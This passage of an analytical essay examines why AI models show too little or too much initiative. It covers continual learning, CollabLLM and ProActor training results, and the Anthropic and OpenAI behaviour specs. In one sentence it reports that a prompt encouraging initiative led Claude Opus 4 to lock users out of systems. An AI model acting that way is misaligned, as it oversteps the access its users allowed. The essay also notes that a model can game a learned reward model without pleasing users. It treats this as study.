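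One reply is that users already have the tools they need. In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler calls the problem a "Skill Issue" and argues that these limits exist only for people who don't use the technology fully. Someone defending this view might add that Patel could have told Claude Code to record the reason for every change, that an editor's assistant could keep hundreds of corrected passages in a long context window, and that human employees also depend on handbooks and notes.

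The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a different objection in a comment on Patel's essay, arguing that training on feedback could work much as human learning does. He thought current models were simply worse at it, because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. He added that for most useful tasks, something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding AI back.

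By December 2025 Patel expected progress to be gradual. He thought AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that matching human learning might take another five to ten. He also posed a dilemma, which *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces. AI companies spend heavily on training models to use particular tools, such as web browsers and Excel. If models will soon learn such skills on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. The first half of the dilemma is weak, because a company that trains a skill once can give it to every user, which may be cheaper than having millions of copies learn it separately.

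The evidence from 2026 supports written memory where the knowledge is easy to write down. Access to the history raised scores on LongMemEval-V2 from 14.1% to 72.5%, and written procedures in Anthropic's shop prevented mistakes the agent had kept making. Greenblatt's point about other obstacles has also held up well, since METR's time horizons have lengthened sharply since early 2025 even though the models don't learn on the job as people do.

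Patel's case is stronger for taste and judgement, which people find hard to put into words. Examples of Epoch AI's house style didn't stop Claude Fable 5.1 from overloading its chart. Its successor did better in the trial a month later, but because of Anthropic's training rather than experience at Epoch. Employers would expect a new employee to improve by working there. A direct test of Patel's claim would give an assistant and a new employee the same job and feedback for six months, then compare how much each improved. The memory tests of 2026 score answers and individual tasks instead.

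## Prompting and training as remedies: inability or habit

A model that wishes the user a safe drive when it could have suggested how to pack the car may be unable to recognise the need. Or it may be able to, but have learned in training to end the conversation politely once the user says a job is finished. ProactBench would give both models the same score, although they need different remedies. An instruction or a little further training can change a habit, while an inability usually requires a better model.

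### Telling the two apart

If a short instruction produces the missing behaviour, the model already had the ability. GPT-5, for example, rarely looked at its finished pages until researchers told it to check them. More alarmingly, a prompt that encouraged initiative was enough to make Claude Opus 4 lock users out of systems.

When a model fails despite a clear instruction and full information, that suggests inability rather than habit. Lu and colleagues told models to offer only essential help, but most still often offered unneeded help. GPT-4o-mini did so even when the user was just switching between programs.

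The instruction mustn't give away the answer, though. "Warn me if I forget my cello" identifies the need, so a model that obeys has shown only that it can remember. "Mention anything I may have overlooked" is a fairer test. ProactBench's preference study has the same problem. The model that wrote the better replies was given the scoring criteria, so the study is weak evidence that the failure is a habit.

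False alarms also matter, because a model can ask every necessary question simply by asking one after every request. This only lowers its threshold for acting and does not make it better at recognising when a question is needed.

| Needs met after a general instruction | False alarms | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many more | About the same | Habit |
| Many more | Many more | The reluctance was a habit, but the model can't tell when help is needed |
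| About the same | About the same | Inability, or a habit too strong for a prompt |

ATRBench's results mostly fit the second row. When the prompt required a question, nearly all the models asked one, but few of the questions were about a preference that mattered.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Further training tests a remedy, and it can also help identify the cause. A few thousand examples teach a model very little about the world, so if they restore the behaviour, the model probably already had most of the knowledge it needed.

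### What a next-reply reward teaches

After learning to predict text, a chat model usually goes through preference training. In the best-known form, people compare alternative replies to the same message, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rewards mostly cover one reply at a time, so training does little to encourage the model to ask questions or help users work out what they want. A finished draft looks more helpful than a question, and the person comparing them never sees how the conversation would have continued.

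Suppose a user asks for a speech for a colleague's farewell party without saying whether it should be funny or serious, and both are equally likely. A speech in the right tone is worth 10 points to the user, and one in the wrong tone is worth 2. If the first draft has the wrong tone, the user explains and gets a second one, worth 7 because of the lost time. If the assistant asks about the tone first, the speech is right, but the effort of answering reduces its value to the user by half a point. A rater gives the question itself 3 points, because it is sensible but contains no speech.

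| | Score of the first reply | Value after two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Write the speech at once | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 |
| Ask about the tone | 3 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |

Training on the first column teaches the model to write at once, and training on the second teaches it to ask. But if the model can guess the tone correctly with probability q, writing at once is worth 10q + 7(1 − q), or 7 + 3q, in the second column, so asking is better only if q is below about 83%. If an earlier message mentions that the colleague hates jokes, the model should write the speech without asking.

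One of Wu and colleagues' cases shows the same pattern. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and dropped common words, which the user hadn't requested. The code was still wrong after the user objected. The trained model first asked about such choices and then got the code right. An LLM judge that rated only the helpfulness of the first reply scored the immediate code higher, while a reward based on the next two or three turns scored the questions much higher.

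This account describes training practice up to early 2025. Developers have since trained models on many longer tasks with checkable results, where the reward depends on the outcome rather than the next reply. This doesn't necessarily teach a model to ask questions, because asking also goes unrewarded when a task contains everything the model needs and there is no user to answer.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

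Wu and colleagues replaced the next-reply reward with an estimate of how a reply affects everything that follows:

MR(m) = E[R(h, m, f)]

Here m is the reply, h is the conversation so far and f is a possible continuation. The researchers estimated the average E by simulating the next few turns, with a language model playing a user who has a goal in mind. R increases with success at the task and with an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and it decreases with the amount of text the user has to read and write. A question can therefore earn a high reward only if the answer improves the result enough to justify the extra turn.

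They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in this way and compared it with two untrained versions, one with a prompt encouraging it to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. The table shows the trained version that produced the study's headline figures. The document score measures similarity to a target article.

| | Untrained | Untrained, prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing (similarity score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
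| Coding (% passed) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The study reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better baseline. On coding, the gain was two more problems solved out of every hundred. The prompt alone achieved about 61% of the trained model's gain on documents, 46% on coding and 27% on maths. So part of the failure to ask was a habit that a prompt could change. But the prompted model also asked unnecessary questions, and training did more to fix that.

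In a study, 201 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three versions, without knowing which. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. It cut time by 15.6% compared with the prompted version, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over". A participant with the trained model also complained of having to repeat information. These are good results with real users, who can get bored, unlike simulated ones. But the participants were paid to do short writing tasks, and the model is far weaker than those of 2026.

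Wu and colleagues also tested whether the habit of asking carried over to a new task. They gave their coding-trained model a mix of clear and ambiguous questions about passages of text. The model was supposed to ask what the ambiguous questions meant and answer the rest.

| | Asks when the question is ambiguous (%) | Asks when the question is clear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16.3 | 9.6 |
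| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 52.8 | 27.7 |

The habit of asking carried over, but the trained model asked about three times as often whether the question was ambiguous or clear. If one question in ten were ambiguous, a thousand questions would lead to about 53 useful requests for clarification and 249 needless ones. A model that becomes readier to ask would normally start asking in less promising cases, so keeping the same proportion of useful requests suggests some improvement in judgement, although the user would still have to answer nearly five needless requests for every useful one.

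### Learning from rejected suggestions

Lu and colleagues trained on a simpler signal, whether a user would accept an unrequested offer of help. For each event on a user's screen, they had nine language models propose tasks and kept five of the proposals. Annotators could accept or reject each one, or reject them all if the user didn't seem to need help. The option to reject them all lets a reward model learn that making no offer can be the right choice, which it couldn't learn from comparing one offer with another.

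The researchers used the resulting reward model in place of the user's verdict. They then fine-tuned two small models on 6,790 simulated events. In one test case, a user who was connecting a website to a payment service searched for a tutorial on authentication. GPT-4o stayed silent because the user seemed to be making progress, while the fine-tuned Llama model offered to summarise the search results.

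After training, false alarms fell from 61.8% to 50.2% of offers for Llama and from 56.0% to 50.2% for Qwen. Both models still caught nearly every need, so the improvement didn't come simply from offering help less often. But about half their offers were still unwanted, and the researchers observed that even the trained models tended to help as much as possible.

The gains carried over from simulated events to events recorded from real users, but both sets covered coding, writing and daily life. The study doesn't show how the models would do in other settings, such as a hospital ward or a family calendar. The reward model also scored the test. A model trained with its judgments can learn to match them even where people would disagree, which would raise the scores without making users any happier.

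A further experiment suggests that better feedback alone doesn't give a model better judgement. The researchers showed untrained models the reward model's assessment of a draft suggestion and let them revise it. GPT-4o-mini's false alarms fell from 64.7% to 36.5%, but the share of needs it caught fell from 100% to 55.5%. GPT-4o's false alarms fell only from 51.9% to 44.7%, while the share of needs it caught fell from 98.1% to 56.8%. Both models mostly responded to criticism by offering help less often. This points to inability more than habit, because they could easily change how often they offered help but had trouble working out which offers would be welcome.

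### Training the moment to act

A suggestion that the user accepts can still come too early or too late, and there may be several good moments for it. Suppose a borrower mentions a new job early in a call with a mortgage adviser. An assistant could prepare a request for new payslips then or at any later point in the call. Training a model to copy one labelled moment would penalise it for choosing any of the other good ones.

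In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) therefore trained on windows of acceptable moments. A language model read each complete conversation and marked the turns at which each action would have been useful. The model in training saw only the conversation so far and proposed several sets of actions at every turn, and the training favoured the sets with higher rewards. Some rewards came from an LLM judge with written criteria for proactive behaviour. Others combined the judge's verdict with how closely the actions matched the marked ones. Copying the labelled moments directly ranked worst overall of all the methods on the customer-service data.

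The researchers trained a compressed 14-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on customer-service chats and mortgage calls. In the table, a timely action is one the model proposes before the action's window closes, and a false trigger is an action the model calls ready although the markings don't support it. The changes are relative to the same model before training.

| Data and reward | Timely actions (%) | Change | False triggers (%) | Change |
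|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, judge only | 23.5 | +57% | 7.1 | +247% |
| Customer service, judge plus best match | 25.2 | +44% | 10.9 | +190% |
| Mortgage calls, judge only | 8.5 | +252% | 3.6 | +520% |
| Mortgage calls, judge plus best match | 5.0 | +105% | 1.3 | +153% |
| Mortgage calls, judge plus average match | 4.0 | +44% | 0.7 | −17% |

In four of the five rows, false triggers rose faster than timely actions. The timing score also favours eager systems, because an action counts as timely however early it comes. When the researchers gave the judge more weight, timely actions and false triggers increased together, as they would with a lower threshold for acting.

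The last row shows that a model can improve on both, probably because this reward averages over every action the model proposes, so each poor proposal lowers it. With a reward for the best match, the model can make several poor proposals without penalty as long as one is good. The improvement was modest, however, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did better without this training. When instructed to reason first, it reached 7.6% timely actions on the mortgage calls with almost no false triggers.

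Prompting involves a similar trade-off. In the customer-service test, telling GPT-5.1 to reason before proposing anything cut its false triggers by 64%, but also its timely actions by 19%.

Ding and colleagues present their approach as general because it worked on two kinds of conversation. This shows that developers can repeat the training elsewhere, but not that a model trained on customer service would know when to act in a mortgage call. They didn't test that kind of transfer, or any other family of models. A company with thousands of recorded calls could still use the method for its own calls. Transfer matters much more for a personal assistant, which faces new kinds of situation every week.

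### Restraint by design

Developers could train models to take far more initiative, and one reason they don't is that they don't want to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave, and neither prescribes a purely reactive model.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says that Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. It should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but avoid unnecessary questions during simple tasks. The constitution also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Anthropic uses the document in training, and it sets a higher standard for what Claude does uninstructed than for what it does on request. Similarly,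 people blame a financial adviser more for moving a client's money into a bad investment if the client never asked for it.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to do more than interpret specific instructions and must use judgement where the instructions give no guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on the limits of that judgement. A model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed". But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's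 decision.

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* supports more initiative than this. It argues that people might want AI models to steer users gently towards actions that benefit everyone, if they were asked about all situations and not only those in which they are the user. It adds that companies should disclose such drives so that the public can check that they aren't a cover for special interests. OpenAI took the opposite position in March 2026. Its *our approach to the model spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously, because OpenAI would otherwise have to settle moral questions on a very broad scale. The dispute is mainly about initiative on behalf of other people, and reminding users about their own passports raises few such questions.

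The lack of initiative that tests measure is therefore partly a design choice. A model that reports a second bug without fixing it is doing what Anthropic wants, but a test that counts only completed repairs would record a failure. Restrictions in the harness have the same effect. For example, OpenAI's dots can't rebook a flight during research they start themselves, however well the model understands the problem.

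But the written rules don't explain most of the failures in the tests. They mainly restrict acting without permission, whereas many models failed to mention something or to ask. Both companies want their models to ask when a request is unclear, so a coding agent that silently guesses is not following either company's document. Neither document requires a model to offer only good wishes when someone mentions loading a car.

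The documents also describe intended behaviour, which training may not fully produce. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Training for restraint could also have unintended effects. Askell and Carlsmith warn that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often changes its wider understanding of itself. In their example, a model that must always recommend professional help may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model that learns to leave other people's files alone might also learn that problems outside its task are not its concern, and stop mentioning them. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training a copy of a model not to repair unrelated faults, then counting how many faults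 the copy and the original each report.
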